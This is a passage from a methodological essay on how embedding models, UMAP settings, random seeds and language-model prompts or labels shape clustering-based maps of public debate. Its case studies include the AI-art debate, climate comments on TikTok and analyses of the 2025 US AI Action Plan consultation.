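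These error rates may not carry over to clustering, because they were measured on finding arguments for a given claim, whereas in clustering the analyst would attach one instruction to every comment. The wording of that instruction is another choice to add to the specification. "Represent the writer's position on licensing", "represent the writer's main concern" and "represent the writer's reasons" call for three different groupings, and an analyst who reports only "we embedded the comments" conceals which one was used. Sparacino and colleagues evaluated their models with ten wordings that had not appeared in training, but their headline figures are averages, and an analyst who will use a single wording needs to know how much the result varies between wordings.

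### Swapping one embedding model for another

In their configuration study, Eklund and colleagues compared two embedding methods on three collections of news articles. One was BERT, a neural language model that they trained further on each collection, and the other was Doc2Vec, an older method that learns its embeddings from the collection itself. They also compared UMAP with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most. For each combination, the table gives the best adjusted Rand index reached with k-means, measured against the articles' known sections.

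| Collection | BERT, UMAP | BERT, PCA | Doc2Vec, UMAP | Doc2Vec, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNACK | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| AG News | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Reuters | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

On AG News and Reuters, changing the embedding made far more difference than changing the reduction method. On SNACK, changing the embedding made almost no difference, possibly because Eklund and colleagues chose largely unrelated sections, such as food and armed conflict. The gap between BERT and Doc2Vec is probably larger than the one an analyst would face today, because analysts now usually choose between two models of BERT's kind. Two such models may well perform alike when sorting news into sections, but not necessarily when identifying stance, since results for the four models in Blair and colleagues' harder test ranged from 6 to 48 per cent.

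Two embeddings can also score similarly against known labels while producing different clusters. Suppose a consultation has equal numbers of comments on four subjects: costs, jobs, oversight and open models. The map from one embedding merges costs with jobs, the map from another merges oversight with open models, and each is otherwise correct. In a large corpus, each map has an adjusted Rand index of 0.71 against the four true subjects, but the index between the two maps is only 0.47. A comparison based on labels would rate the embeddings equally, but readers of the two maps would see different debates. Eklund and colleagues' scores of 0.56 and 0.55 on SNACK could come from nearly identical groupings or from quite different ones.

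### Varying the layout

Atzberger, Cech and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of map layouts, reported in *A Large-Scale Sensitivity Analysis on Latent Embeddings and Dimensionality Reductions*. They produced 38,941 two-dimensional layouts from three collections: newsgroup posts, song lyrics and texts on seven academic subjects. They represented the documents in six ways, from plain word counts to LDA and BERT, and drew the maps with t-SNE, UMAP, multidimensional scaling (which preserves the distances between all documents as closely as possible) and self-organising maps (which assign documents to cells in a grid).

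They then compared pairs of layouts that differed in only one respect: small random changes to the word counts, one setting moved to its next value, or a different random seed. They used ten measures of similarity to check whether documents kept the same seven nearest neighbours, whether the larger distances and the arrangement of the known categories stayed the same, and whether the categories remained as easy to tell apart.

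t-SNE kept neighbours together best, both when the settings changed and when the seed did. This contradicts its reputation for instability, although the measures disregard rotation, and a reader who sees the same map turned upside down may well think that it has changed. UMAP's neighbourhoods shifted considerably with its settings, but its overall arrangement held up much better, and across seeds that arrangement was the steadiest of all. Self-organising maps were the most sensitive to their settings, and multidimensional scaling could change its neighbourhoods a great deal with the seed.

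The comparison of settings is a little unfair to UMAP. Each step in the test at least doubled UMAP's number of neighbours, from 2 to 5 to 10 and on up to 200, while most steps in t-SNE's corresponding setting were proportionally much smaller. t-SNE also did better in the comparison of seeds, which does not have this problem.

Atzberger and colleagues recommend t-SNE on this basis, and LDA for analysts who mainly want layouts that don't depend on the seed. But a stable t-SNE layout can still show false clusters, since they may appear in every run. The LDA layouts also responded poorly to changes in the word counts, so part of their stability may come from discarding differences between documents.

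### Why neighbours can change while scores do not

Eklund and colleagues varied UMAP's number of neighbours from 5 to 2,560 and found little effect on overall performance. They advise analysts to choose whatever setting runs fastest. This doesn't necessarily contradict the shifting neighbourhoods that Atzberger and colleagues found, because the two groups measured different things.

SNACK contains 2,836 articles about sport. A report on a tennis match could swap all seven of its nearest neighbours for other sports reports and stay in the sports cluster. Atzberger and colleagues would record a large change, while Eklund and colleagues would record none. Eklund and colleagues' score would stay the same even if some articles moved to another cluster, as long as the new grouping made as many mistakes as the old one.

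The advice therefore applies to sorting texts into a few broad and fairly distinct subjects. Comments on AI licensing all share one subject, and the groups of interest are finer divisions within it. At that scale, a change in a comment's neighbours can change which group it joins. An analyst who picks UMAP's settings for speed should at least check that the finer groups still appear under different settings.

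### How far two runs agree

BERTopic-style pipelines return different clusters when only the seed changes. *TriTopic* (Egger, 2026) reports an adjusted Rand index of about 0.72 between runs of standard implementations. In the four-subject consultation, a map that merged two of the four subjects had an agreement of 0.71 with a correct map, so changing the seed alone would make a substantial difference.

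However, Egger is promoting a rival method and gives the figure in passing, without naming the corpus or the settings. The paper's stability analysis instead measures the spread across three seeds in how well the topics match known labels. That spread was 0.026 for BERTopic and 0.007 for TriTopic on a scale from 0 to 1. Both are small, but as with the two maps of the consultation, runs can match the labels equally well and still disagree with each other.

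In *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025, extensively revised in July 2026), a study of the public debate about AI art, Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein ran UMAP with 30 seeds and combined the results into a consensus. On average, the clusters from a single run matched the consensus clusters with an adjusted Rand index of 0.71. This is close to Egger's number only by coincidence, because it measures agreement between a run and a consensus, and the pipeline used k-means instead of BERTopic's usual HDBSCAN. Two single runs would usually agree with each other less than either does with their consensus. Neither figure is a precise estimate for BERTopic, but together they make it unwise to assume that a second run would reproduce the first.

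With HDBSCAN, the number of texts left without a topic can also vary. In Compton's runs on the larger of two corpora, BERTopic left between 41,846 and 62,180 sentences unassigned. Compton varied the settings as well as the random seed, so the seed accounts for only an unknown part of that range. A reader who looks only at the named topics would not notice that a map had lost or gained about 20,000 sentences.

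### What averaging removes from a map of the AI-art debate

Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein collected 125 documents, including news articles, podcasts and legal filings, and cut them into 1,736 passages of about 250 words. They embedded the passages with e5-large-v2 and used UMAP to reduce the embeddings to five dimensions, once with each of the 30 seeds. They then averaged the distances between passages across the 30 layouts, ran UMAP again on the averages, and divided the result into 20 topics with k-means.

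Averaging the distances between passages across runs works better than averaging their positions, which gave an agreement of only 0.56 between single runs and the consensus. Suppose two passages are 1 unit apart in 20 runs and 7 units apart in the other 10. Their average distance is 3, which reflects the variation between runs. A single run would show them either 1 or 7 units apart, depending on the seed.

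Averaging the 30 runs removes much of the variation caused by the random seed, although the final UMAP and k-means steps are still partly random. It does not remove the effects of choices that all the runs share, including the documents, the passage length, the number of neighbours and, above all, the embedding model. If UMAP produces the same false gap in every run, the average will contain it too.

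The shared embedding matters for the study's main finding. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein took survey answers from 252 artists, turned them into sentences such as "I agree that AI art models are a threat to art workers", and placed them on the map. Of the 1,259 sentences, 94.9 per cent fell into two of the 20 topics, and 15 topics received none. The researchers conclude that public debate compresses artists' varied concerns into a narrow region.

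Some of that compression probably comes from the embedding. When artists were asked whether AI art models were a positive development, 116 agreed, 69 disagreed and 67 were unsure, but all 252 answers were assigned to the same topic. The sentences for these answers share nearly all their words, and the study's embedding model, e5-large-v2, favoured the reversed opinion in 73 per cent of Blair and colleagues' rewritten cases. The answers might well have been grouped together whatever newspapers and podcasts had published about AI art. The study notes that the map grouped them by their first-person phrasing and lists its use of a single embedding model as a limitation, but still attributes the pattern to public discourse.

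The embedding captured some differences in stance. Artists who agreed that AI was a threat fell in one topic and those who disagreed in another, but the unsure artists fell in the same topic as those who agreed. Of 38 answers about compensation that artists had written in their own words, 84 per cent fell in the same region as the corresponding template sentences. This supports the templates to some extent but not the embedding, since the same model placed both the answers and the template sentences.

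The number of sentences also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Three of the survey's five themes had only three possible answers each, so 755 of the 1,259 sentences are copies of just nine distinct sentences. All copies of a sentence land in the same place, yet the study's significance tests count each copy as a separate observation.

The concentration persisted at every number of topics (K) tested between 10 and 30, with the four topics containing the most sentences from artists always holding over 91 per cent of those sentences. Repeating the analysis with a second embedding model would have been a more informative check, because opposite answers that lie very close together will usually share a topic at any of those values of K.

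The style of the sources also seems to have shaped the topics. Four topics that together hold 34.8 per cent of the passages have keywords typical of speech, such as "know", "really", "yeah" and "gonna", and the corpus includes transcripts of podcasts and interviews. A reader of the map would take these topics for areas of debate, although the main thing their passages share may be that they were spoken.

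Two people and four language models then interpreted each topic independently, and the research team settled the names by consensus. A panel guards against one person's bias, but the four models come from only two companies, so it offers fewer than six independent opinions. Much of the study's argument also depends on these names. The study presents it as significant that the statement about AI as a threat landed in a topic called "AI as Creative Collaborator", and that all the claims about ownership landed in "AI Art Authenticity and Human Creativity". The top keywords of these two topics are "ai, art, human, data" and "ai, art, artists, image, human". If the topics had been called "Artists and AI data" and "Artists and AI images", the same statements would not have looked misplaced.

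## Experiments on prompts and labels

Language models name the groups on many discourse maps. Analysts also use them to sort texts into categories listed in a prompt and to merge small clusters into a few large ones. Each of these uses can make texts that share a subject look as if they take the same side.

An analyst who has a model sort texts into sides also chooses those sides. A prompt might read, "Does this comment come from the safety camp or the industry camp?" The model then has to put every comment in one of the two, including one from someone who worries about the cost to start-ups but still wants licences. The output will show two camps even if the comments contain none.

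When a model merges clusters, the merging rule can create the apparent factions. A model instructed to merge clusters on similar subjects might group safety tests and licence fees as "rules for developers". If it is instead instructed to merge clusters with similar attitudes, it first has to assign each cluster an attitude, even if the cluster's members disagree.

Naming a finished cluster leaves its members where they are. It changes only what readers believe about them.

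### What three names for one cluster imply

Suppose a cluster contains 200 comments about testing AI models before release. In 110 of them the writer wants the government to require tests, in 50 the writer wants testing to stay voluntary, and 40 only discuss how to test, for example who should design the questions. A language model could reasonably produce any of these names:

| Name | What it implies | What the comments may not support |
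|---|---|---|
| Model testing | The comments are about testing models | Very little, if a reader confirms the subject |
| Safety advocates | The writers are a type of person, care mainly about safety and campaign for it | Some of the 110 may sell testing services, and some of the 50 may fear that compulsory tests give false reassurance |
| Supporters of regulation | The writers favour regulation in general | 50 oppose the rule under discussion, 40 take no position, and some of the 110 may want tests instead of licences |

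An official who sees the label "Supporters of regulation" on the map could report that 200 people support regulation, when only 110 support even this one rule. The label also makes the group look like a faction, although the comments cover a single question.

A model can arrive at such a name without making any obvious mistake, because many pipelines show it only a few texts from each cluster. If the analyst picks three of these 200 comments at random, all three will favour compulsory tests about 16 per cent of the time, and the prompt will contain no sign of disagreement. Pipelines usually pick the most typical comments instead, and these tend to resemble each other, so the real risk may well be higher. Keywords don't help much either, since both sides write about "testing", "release" and "safety".

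### Testing topics and names on people

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) introduced two small games to test whether topics make sense to people. In word intrusion, which Gad and colleagues gave to GPT-4o, a person looks for a stray word mixed in with a topic's five most probable words. Most people can find "apple" among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow". In one topic from *New York Times* articles, the five words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven out of eight people picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic.

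In topic intrusion, a person reads the start of a document and sees four topics, three of which are prominent in the document according to the model, and tries to pick out the fourth. People's choices matched the models' results best on documents with one clear subject, such as the Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, and worst on wide-ranging ones, such as the article on books, which covers history, science and commerce. Many consultation responses are also wide-ranging.

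The games also showed that a model's statistical fit is a poor guide to how readable its topics are. Of the three kinds of topic model in the study, the one that usually predicted unseen documents best produced the topics that people found hardest to understand. But Chang and colleagues tested only whether people recognise a common subject, so the invented cluster on model testing would pass easily, even though its members disagree about whether to require tests. The games also didn't involve names for the topics.

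Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021), in *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, extended the method to topic labels. They fitted a 100-topic model to Facebook posts by US senators, then collected two labels for each of ten domestic and ten international or military topics. The researchers wrote careful labels after reading the top words and 50 posts for each topic, while research assistants wrote cursory labels from the top words alone.

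Some of the differences matter on a discourse map. One topic was named "Terrorism" in the careful version and "Islamic Extremists" in the cursory one, which replaces a subject with a group of people. Another was "Healthcare/Reproductive Rights" in the careful version and "Planned Parenthood" in the cursory one. The topic's ten most probable words include "health", "coverage" and "medicaid" but nothing about reproduction. Ying and colleagues point out that finding that female legislators talk more about healthcare means something quite different from finding that they talk more about reproductive rights.

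Trained online workers then read posts on domestic policy, each shown with four labels. In one task they looked for the label that did not belong, and in the other they chose the best label. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| Task | Careful names | Cursory names |
|---|---|---|
| Find the wrong name, when it is also domestic | 70% | 49% |
| Find the wrong name, when it is international or military | 93% | 94% |
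| Choose the best name, when the others are also domestic | 79% | 72% |
| Choose the best name, when the others are international or military | 96% | 92% |

Reading the posts made a large difference when the wrong name was close in subject to the right one, but no difference when the two subjects were far apart. A label test can therefore make careless names look excellent if its wrong names are easy to rule out.

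Even the harder version would not show that "Supporters of regulation" is a bad name. If the other options were "Copyright", "Energy use" and "Jobs", many people would probably choose it for a comment that opposes compulsory tests, because no other option concerns testing. The tasks measure whether a name separates one topic from the others, and a name can do that even if it is wrong about the opinions of half the writers. The tasks would detect this problem only if the options included "Model testing" and some of the comments came from opponents. Asking readers to vote on a name is also risky, because Ying and colleagues found that workers tended to prefer specific names for a document even when the topic was much broader.

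### Names written by language models

In direct tests, language models mostly name clusters well, at least when the names describe subjects. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) found that readable names from a model identified clusters about as well as lists of characteristic terms did. The cluster's key terms were the most important part of the prompt, followed by the titles of representative papers. Titles of highly cited papers could mislead the model, because such papers are often not typical of their clusters. In a consultation, a long submission from a famous company might mislead it in the same way. Older and simpler models also produced names that differed somewhat in meaning from those of newer models, so an analyst who updates a map with a new model may see names change even though the debate has not.

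Another comparison, *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (2026), ranked seven ways of describing research clusters and found that the model's results depended on how much information it received. For agreement with the clusters, descriptions by people had an average rank between 5 and 6, about the same as the model's in a "blind" condition. In a "labeled" condition, the model's descriptions ranked between 2 and 2.4. The human descriptions were a weak baseline, though, with a median adjusted Rand index of 0.04.

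Models' labels and summaries also came close to a legal expert's in *A document processing pipeline for the construction of a dataset* (2025), which covers judgments of the Italian Supreme Court. Part of the evidence is a UMAP plot in which the two sets lie near each other. That is reasonable evidence that they describe the same subjects, but it would be weak evidence about whether a label names a subject or a side, because a general-purpose embedding would probably also put "Model testing" near "Supporters of model testing".

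A convincing name can also make a poor grouping harder to notice. Li and colleagues describe the topics of one system, LLooM, as "reasonable and appealing" even though repeated summarising had lowered its scores for grouping the documents. One remedy is to read more than the most typical texts. In the test by Hoyle and colleagues, people judge seven further documents, ranging from strong members of the topic to weak ones. In the invented cluster, some of those seven would probably contain arguments against compulsory tests.

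None of this work is about political camps, and the scientific clusters were narrow subjects within one discipline. It supports using a language model to name subjects, but it doesn't show whether a model can be trusted to name sides. Much also depends on the prompt. When Gad and colleagues used a prompt about risks, the model produced a "risks" label for a topic about board meetings.

### Merging clusters by stance

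In *Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse*, Gao, Shan and colleagues (2026) explicitly prompted GPT-5 to merge clusters of comments by attitude. They divided about 116,000 TikTok comments into 21 clusters with k-means, then gave GPT-5 the comments nearest each cluster's centre and told it to group the clusters "according to shared rhetorical patterns and communicative stances toward climate change". This produced six profiles, including "Pro-Science / Rationalist" and "Conspiratorial / Anti-Climate", plus a leftover group of emojis and other noise.

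This works only if the comments in a cluster share a stance, and some clusters were mixed. The paper's appendix calls one of them "Explainers + Conspiracies", while the main text calls it "Natural causes – not man-made" and includes it in the conspiratorial profile. Of the ten comments nearest its centre, only about three suggest a natural cause. Two others mention thermal expansion and land ice, the standard explanation of rising sea levels, and another denies that "spraying of skies" has anything to do with it.

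The error seems to have affected later steps of the study. ChatGPT wrote a description of each profile, and its description of the conspiratorial profile gives "'thermal expansion' alongside 'sky spraying'" as an example of how members mix science with conspiracy. In the mixed cluster, thermal expansion appears as ordinary physics, and sky spraying appears in a comment that rejects it. Gao and colleagues then had GPT-5 answer as each profile would, and as the conspiratorial profile it failed to reject 96 per cent of false claims about climate change.

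In a similar case involving party politics, one cluster consists mainly of appeals to vote for Democrats but also includes "Vote red, blue is crazy". The cluster became part of "Ideological / Political Combatants", a profile whose members, according to its description, attack Republicans and "rally support for Democrats". A Republican's comment is therefore counted in a profile that reads like a Democratic camp.

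Gao and colleagues acknowledge that another model or prompt could give different profiles. They also state that the profiles describe comments, and that one user can write comments in several profiles. But names like "Combatants" and "Observers" refer to people, and a reader who sees only the table will probably think the profiles do too. The comments also don't form very distinct groups. When the researchers tried HDBSCAN, it left 90 per cent of them unassigned.

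A prompt can also influence themes without mentioning stance. *Stakeholder Suite* (Chenene, Rouhier and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that the French energy company ENGIE has used on more than ten renewable energy projects. The tool's prompt for grouping topics into themes gives the model the role of an "energy journalist" who can "confront stakeholders' statements with the strategic, technical, and financial challenges" of the project. A later prompt changes the role to an economic journalist and allows at most ten themes.

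For a hydrogen project in Belgium, the tool produced exactly ten themes. They include market dynamics, infrastructure, environmental impact, partnerships, and "Belgium as Regional and European Hydrogen Hub", which sounds more like an ambition than a subject of debate. None is about opposition from residents. The role instruction may have contributed to this absence, or the documents may have contained little opposition. For a solar project in southern France, the tool did find conflicts over land use and complaints about public participation. Running the tool on the same documents with the role of a local resident would show how much the role matters.

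Stakeholder Suite handles sides better than the climate study does, because it names themes in one step and classifies arguments as for, against or neutral in another. This also makes it possible to check the classification. Chenene and colleagues had three annotators label 350 arguments about one project. Among arguments grouped by theme, every argument the model labelled as opposing did oppose the project, but the model found only 61 per cent of the opposing arguments. It labelled about 10 per cent too few arguments as supporting. A count of these labels would understate the opposition.

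### Rewording the prompt

Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, tested how much a model's labels depend on the exact wording of the prompt. They used two tasks on each of six datasets. A separate program paraphrased every prompt, producing versions that ranged from close rewordings to near nonsense, and GPT-3.5 labelled up to 500 texts with each version. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when all versions give the same labels and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. They used 0.8 as a rough benchmark.

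When the researchers ran one prompt 30 times, the labels usually agreed well. Mild rewording had a larger effect. In seven of the 12 tasks, agreement soon fell below 0.8 or swung widely. These included both tasks on whether a tweet was for or against Donald Trump, but not the task of guessing a senator's party from a tweet.

Some of the instability came from incorrectly formatted answers. In two tasks about the issue voters considered most important, GPT-3.5 often failed to answer in the required format, and agreement rose sharply once the researchers removed those answers. Removing them did little for a task that asked the model to predict people's votes from short profiles without their party or ideology, probably because the profiles contained too little information for any prompt wording to help.

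Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often a model's labels lead to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. From these they formed 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They ran a significance test for each hypothesis on the human labels, then repeated it on labels from 18 language models with several prompts.

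Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31 per cent of hypotheses, and labels from the smallest models did so for about half. Each figure is the average of two error rates. When the human labels showed no difference between groups, GPT-4o's labels showed one in 26 per cent of cases. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's missed it in 32 per cent of cases and reversed it in 4 per cent, for a total error rate of 36 per cent. Labels chosen at random had an average error rate of 53 per cent, so the smallest models were hardly better than random.

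The risk ranged from 5 per cent for detecting humour to more than 65 per cent, with some models, for classifying the ideology of tweets, a task much closer to mapping factions. It was highest for borderline results, which a few changed labels can move across the threshold. A second team of human annotators would presumably reverse some of these results too, so not all of the 31 per cent is specific to language models.

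An analyst who wants a particular answer can often get it by trying different models and prompts. For 94 per cent of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70 per cent.

Baumann and colleagues report that small changes in a prompt's wording can change the accuracy of the labels considerably. In their statistical analysis of what predicts wrong conclusions, prompt design accounted for less than 1 per cent of the explained variation, but this does not show that prompts hardly matter. The analysis explained only 15 per cent of the total variation. It recorded only whether a prompt included examples and how detailed it was, and it held the accuracy of the labels constant, although better accuracy is the main thing a good prompt provides.

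Both studies mainly used models that are now well behind the best ones. GPT-4o was more stable than a small DeepSeek model in Barrie and colleagues' comparison, and larger models made fewer errors in Baumann and colleagues' tests, though with diminishing returns. The 31 per cent is therefore probably too high for an analyst with a current model. However, both studies varied the wording while trying to keep the question the same. Two analysts of the same consultation may ask different questions, one about the theme of each cluster and the other about the kind of people who wrote it. A better model will follow both requests more closely, which could make the analysts' maps differ more.

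### Why consistent labels can still be wrong

Defenders of these methods can reply, with good evidence, that language models often label texts as consistently as people do. In *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026), two experts judged whether a model's themes fitted 1,000 posts from X and Bluesky. The experts agreed closely with each other, and on Bluesky they judged that about 90 per cent of the themes fitted.

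This result is encouraging for themes, but the experts judged only whether a theme adequately matched a post. Someone who reads a comment in favour of compulsory tests could accept both "Model testing" and "Supporters of regulation" as adequate. Before the evaluation, the method can also remove clusters it classifies as incoherent, which are the ones most likely to have misleading names.

A high percentage of agreement can also make a method look better than it is. Gao and colleagues compared ChatGPT's labels for climate misinformation with those of a trained classifier, and the two agreed on 89 per cent of 200 comments. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. The kappa was probably low because most comments belonged to one category, so even two careless labellers would often have agreed.

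Agreement between different models is not independent confirmation. Gao and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to assign the 21 clusters to the profiles without seeing GPT-5's answers. The two models agreed with each other on 19 clusters, but GPT-5.5 agreed with the original grouping on only 16 and Claude on 15. An analyst who had compared only these two models would have thought the grouping almost settled. Both models also had to use the six existing profiles, so their agreement doesn't show that those profiles were the right ones. The AI-art study's labelling panel had a similar weakness.

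Labels that are consistent and mostly accurate can still produce a false finding if the errors fall on one group. Suppose 1,000 companies and 1,000 individuals comment on licensing, and 300 in each group support it. Companies tend to open politely by welcoming the government's proposals, so a model mislabels 100 opposing companies as supporters. It labels everyone else correctly and is therefore 95 per cent accurate. Its labels show support from 40 per cent of companies and 30 per cent of individuals, a difference far beyond the usual threshold for significance. If the model makes the same errors on every run, Krippendorff's alpha will be 1, its maximum.

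In one task, Baumann and colleagues found that some labels scored 93 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. They also found no link between how well human annotators agreed on a task and how risky it was to give that task to a model.

Detecting such errors requires information from outside the model, such as labels from people who have read the comments, or the commenters' own answers to a yes-or-no question. When Baumann and colleagues discarded the models' labels and used just 100 human labels, the rate of false positives fell to around 10 per cent, although a sample that small will miss many real differences.

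## What different analysts found in the same texts

Experiments that change one choice at a time show the effect that choice can have, but in practice two analysts who start from the same texts will differ in many choices at once. To study this, some researchers have given many teams the same data and the same question, so that any differences in their answers must come from the analysis.

### Many teams with one dataset

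In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams used the same records of 146,028 pairs of players and referees to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Each team had to decide, for example, whether to control for a player's position, or for some referees sending off more players than others. The teams chose 21 different combinations of control variables.

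The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. A ratio of 1.31 means that the odds of a red card are 31 per cent higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest, and 0.89 means that they are 11 per cent lower. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. This spread remained after the teams reviewed each other's methods and had a chance to revise their own. It was not readily explained by the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs or their colleagues' ratings of the quality of their work. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction, so the teams mostly disagreed about how large the effect is and how sure to be of it.

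Results diverged further in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), in which 161 researchers in 73 teams used the same survey data from many countries to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. Breznau and colleagues coded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but more than 95 per cent of the variation in the results remained unexplained. This is a problem for multiverse analysis, which can cover only the choices that analysts list.

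A project that Gläser, Glänzel and Scharnhorst introduced in 2017 comes closer to discourse maps. Several teams sorted the same collection of astronomy and astrophysics papers into topics, some using citations between papers and others also using the papers' words. The organisers wanted to know how much of a topic map reflects the structure of a field and how much reflects the method. The teams produced different maps. Unlike the red-card teams, they had no single number to estimate, and they had no agreed list of true topics that could show which map was best.

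In 2025 a US government consultation on AI produced a similar comparison by accident, because several groups analysed the comments separately.

### Four analyses of the AI Action Plan comments

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what to include in an AI Action Plan, which would set the federal government's priorities for AI. The official collection of responses is *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, from NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research. It contains 10,068 responses, after officials removed duplicates and submissions that did not respond to the request.

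Four groups have described what these comments contain. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), concentrates on organisations and the actions they recommend. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), from Harvard, used a language model to assign every comment to a type of institution and to two of six "worldviews". The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the organisations' comments with the finished plan. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used topic models to compare what different types of submitter wrote about.

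| Analysis | Comments used | Unit compared | Method | Categories | Headline finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | 721 from organisations | Recommendation (4,784 in all) | AI extraction, clustering and tagging | 20 topics | Standards and regulation, infrastructure, and data and intellectual property come up most |
| Carvão and colleagues | 9,583 from individuals and organisations | Whole comment | Language model with fixed categories, plus close reading of 45 comments | Six worldviews, three types of institution | Industry and civil society want fundamentally different kinds of governance |
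| IAPP | 755 from organisations | Whole comment | Comparison with the finished plan | Emphasis on innovation or on guardrails | Organisations are split over governance, but some on both sides want guardrails |
| Karakanta and colleagues | Letters to the consultation | Type of submitter | Topic model and word frequencies | Topics found by the model | Individuals worry about AI's impact on life, others more about its development |

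An official who read only the first of these would see a list of subjects that different kinds of organisation emphasise to somewhat different degrees. An official who read the Harvard paper instead would conclude that the country has two opposing camps.

### Which comments count

Part of the difference comes from whose comments are in the corpus. IFP counted 9,313 submissions from individuals and judged more than 8,300 of them, over 90 per cent, to be extremely short, negative and without substance. Carvão and colleagues also wanted to keep only substantive comments, but their filter removed just 485. IFP therefore found at least 17 times as many comments lacking in substance in the same set of texts.

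Whether analysts include submissions from individuals determines what the debate appears to be about. According to IFP, about 95 per cent of these submissions concerned AI and copyright, so copyright would be the subject of about 88 per cent of the whole corpus even if no organisation had mentioned it. Among the organisations' recommendations, data and intellectual property came third. Both rankings are correct, but they describe different populations. When the White House announced the release of the comments, it said they ranged from chip manufacturing and supply chains to workforce training and scientific research, but did not mention copyright.

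Analysts can have good reasons for leaving out short comments. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied the evidence that commenters cite in 40 US government consultations on AI. They dropped 10,452 of 13,698 comments for being shorter than two pages, and at least 8,327 of those dropped came from individuals. The filter suits their question because a one-paragraph comment seldom cites anything. But a map of public opinion based on the remaining 2,664 comments would leave out most of the comments from individuals.

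Tran and colleagues also removed near-duplicates, and give an example from a letter-writing campaign about copyright. The two letters are almost identical, but one writer is an artist in the animation industry and the other owns a small animation business. It is debatable whether such letters represent one voice or two. Two people decided to send them, but a program that detects dense regions of similar texts will detect such a region wherever a campaign supplied a template. NITRD also removed duplicates, but did not state how similar two comments had to be to count as duplicates.

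IFP and the IAPP, by contrast, used nearly the same comments. The IAPP's 755 is exactly the total minus IFP's 9,313 individuals, and IFP used only 34 fewer. Yet the IAPP reports a split over governance while IFP reports topics. The split could hardly have shown up in IFP's list, because people on opposite sides can share a topic, as the two commenters on licensing did. IFP put 194 recommendations under export controls. Most are for stronger or more effective controls, but many are for streamlining the controls and reducing the harm to American companies.

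IFP also counts each recommendation separately, and the organisations made an average of 6.6 each. An organisation that submitted 30 proposals therefore has 30 times the weight of one that argued for a single reform. This is sensible for the database of policy ideas that IFP set out to build, but it makes the topic counts a poor measure of how many organisations care about a topic. The IAPP's article gives no counts for its split between innovation and guardrails, so organisations could be divided evenly or nine to one.

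### How the Harvard prompt sorts people into groups

The Harvard paper by Carvão and colleagues reports the sharpest divide. They also printed their full prompt and published the resulting data, so readers can trace how much of the divide comes from the comments and how much from the rules in the prompt. IFP and the IAPP did not print their instructions in their articles.

The prompt first assigns each commenter to Big Tech, Small Tech or Civil Society. Big Tech consists of 16 named companies, including Uber, Verizon and Lockheed Martin. Small Tech covers venture capital firms and all technology companies not on that list, which by the prompt's wording would include Nvidia. Civil Society includes nearly everyone else: individuals, charities, universities, governments, the media, all trade associations, and large companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase and Boeing.

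The final dataset has 16 comments from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from Civil Society. If IFP's count of individuals is right and Small Tech contains only firms, individuals make up at least 95 per cent of the Civil Society group. Around nine in ten comments in that group would then be from individuals writing about copyright. Comments from charities and campaign groups, the kind of organisations "civil society" normally suggests, hardly affect the percentages here.

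The paper also uses "civil society" in a second way. Its account of what civil society wants, such as bias audits and legal redress for people harmed by AI systems, relies largely on a close reading of 11 submissions from advocacy groups, academic bodies and think tanks. They may well represent such organisations fairly. But a reader who sees their demands next to a chart of 9,318 comments could easily conclude that thousands of people asked for bias audits, when most commenters wrote about the use of creative work to train AI.

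Placing trade associations in Civil Society has the opposite effect, because some of industry's arguments are then counted as Civil Society's. The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, wants one national standard instead of separate state rules, much as Google and Meta do. The paper also attributes a call for voluntary instead of compulsory standards to both ServiceNow, classed as Small Tech, and Johnson & Johnson, classed as Civil Society. If these bodies counted as industry, the gap between industry and the remaining organisations would probably look wider. But Civil Society includes so many individuals that moving a few dozen associations would barely change the totals.

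### How the prompt assigns worldviews

The six worldviews are Accelerationist, Responsible AI Advocate, Open AI Innovator, Safety Advocate, Public Interest AI and National Security Hawk. Carvão and other co-authors had proposed them in a February 2025 paper, two months before the government published the responses, rather than deriving them from the comments. The prompt defines each worldview, lists phrases that commonly go with it, and has the model choose a primary and a secondary worldview for every comment.

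Carvão and colleagues conclude that the earlier categories "proved effective" for sorting the responses. The exercise could hardly have shown otherwise, because the model had to choose from those six. A fairer test would have included a "none of these" option, or had someone group a sample of responses without seeing the list.

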